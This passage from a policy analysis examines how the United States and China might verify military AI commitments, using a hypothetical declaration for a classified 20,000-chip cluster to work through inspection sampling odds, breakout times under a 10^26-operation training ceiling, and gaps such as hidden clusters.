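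Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the United States and China expected to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared testing methods would be a useful step towards comparable capability bands, but Bessent did not promise any results. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

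The clearest statement about military AI came after the Shenzhen summit on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent saying that the leaders agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Xinhua's vaguer account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), quotes Xi on keeping AI under human control but doesn't mention the military. That omission is a reason not to rely on Bessent's wording, though it doesn't mean that China rejects the pledge. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the pledge would work.

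Such a pledge would be very hard to verify. A rival watching a missile strike can't tell whether an officer studied the AI's recommendation for an hour or approved it in two seconds. The pledge also doesn't limit how large a model either country may train.

None of these announcements commits either country to give notice of military AI projects or let the other side check them. But the officials on the incident channel could also use it to give notice of a training run, or to ask about a suspicious building before their own government decided to sabotage it.

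### One declaration for 20,000 classified chips

Suppose two states have agreed to a ceiling of 10^26 training operations, and one of them has a classified cluster of 20,000 chips like those assumed earlier. It gives its rival the following declaration. All the figures in this example are hypothetical.

| Item | What the state declares |
|---|---|
| Chips | 20,000 for classified use, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second |
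| Location | One site on an army base, drawing about 24 MW |
| Training | 30 days' notice before adding more than 10^24 operations to any model |
| Models | A sealed register with 12 entries |
| Capability | Highest result for hacking: band 2 of 4 |
| Visits | Two a year, with inspectors choosing 60 servers at random to examine while the screens are off |

The rival can be fairly confident about the site itself. Satellites can see cooling equipment for 24 MW, and inspectors can check the hardware. With eight chips in each server, there should be 2,500 servers. If the state had secretly put faster chips in 5% of them, the chance that a sample of 60 would include at least one is

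1 − (1 − 0.05)^60 ≈ 95%

The rival can also calculate how quickly this cluster could break the agreement. If each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, training a new model to the ceiling would take

10^26 ÷ (20,000 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 1.25 × 10^7 seconds, or about 145 days

A cautious rival would assume the peak speed instead, which gives about 58 days. Either way, the state could complete a forbidden run between two visits six months apart. The inspectors would see the same servers on both visits, so the rival would have to take the state's word that it had given notice of every large run. Dividing the cluster into small groups with slow connections between them would largely remove this doubt, but the military could no longer train large models there.

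The declaration offers even less protection if the state starts with a commercial model. A model already trained with 9.5 × 10^25 operations would need only 5 × 10^24 more to reach the ceiling, which the cluster could do in about a week. The sealed register should contain the original total, but the rival couldn't read it unless the state opened the entry.

Visits to this site also can't rule out another one. The state might have a second cluster of 20,000 chips in a commercial building, and its rival's estimates of chip sales would be much too imprecise to reveal it. Domestic auditors could reduce the chance that the state had overlooked a cluster, but they would do little to reassure a rival that suspected deliberate cheating.

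A rival that feared automated AI research would also worry that, under the earlier assumptions, these chips could run about 40,000 fast AI researchers at once, and none of that work would require notice. The hacking result wouldn't reassure it much, since the rival couldn't confirm the result and better methods would soon make it out of date. After one year of sixfold progress, about 24 days of training on the cluster could match the best model the ceiling first allowed, using well under 10^26 operations.

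The state has revealed the size and location of its cluster and a rough idea of its hacking ability, but nothing about what its analysts ask the models. The rival now has a reliable description of one site and a list of claims it could use against the state if any proved false. That might be enough for an early-warning agreement, but it wouldn't show that the state had kept to the ceiling.

The two states could improve the arrangement by naming their base models openly, which would reveal little because contracts and press releases often identify the suppliers anyway. They could then require classified clusters to start from models trained with no more than half the permitted operations. Training such a model up to the limit would take this cluster at least 29 days at peak speed, and about 72 days at the more realistic speed. The rival would still need some way to notice that the run had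 begun.
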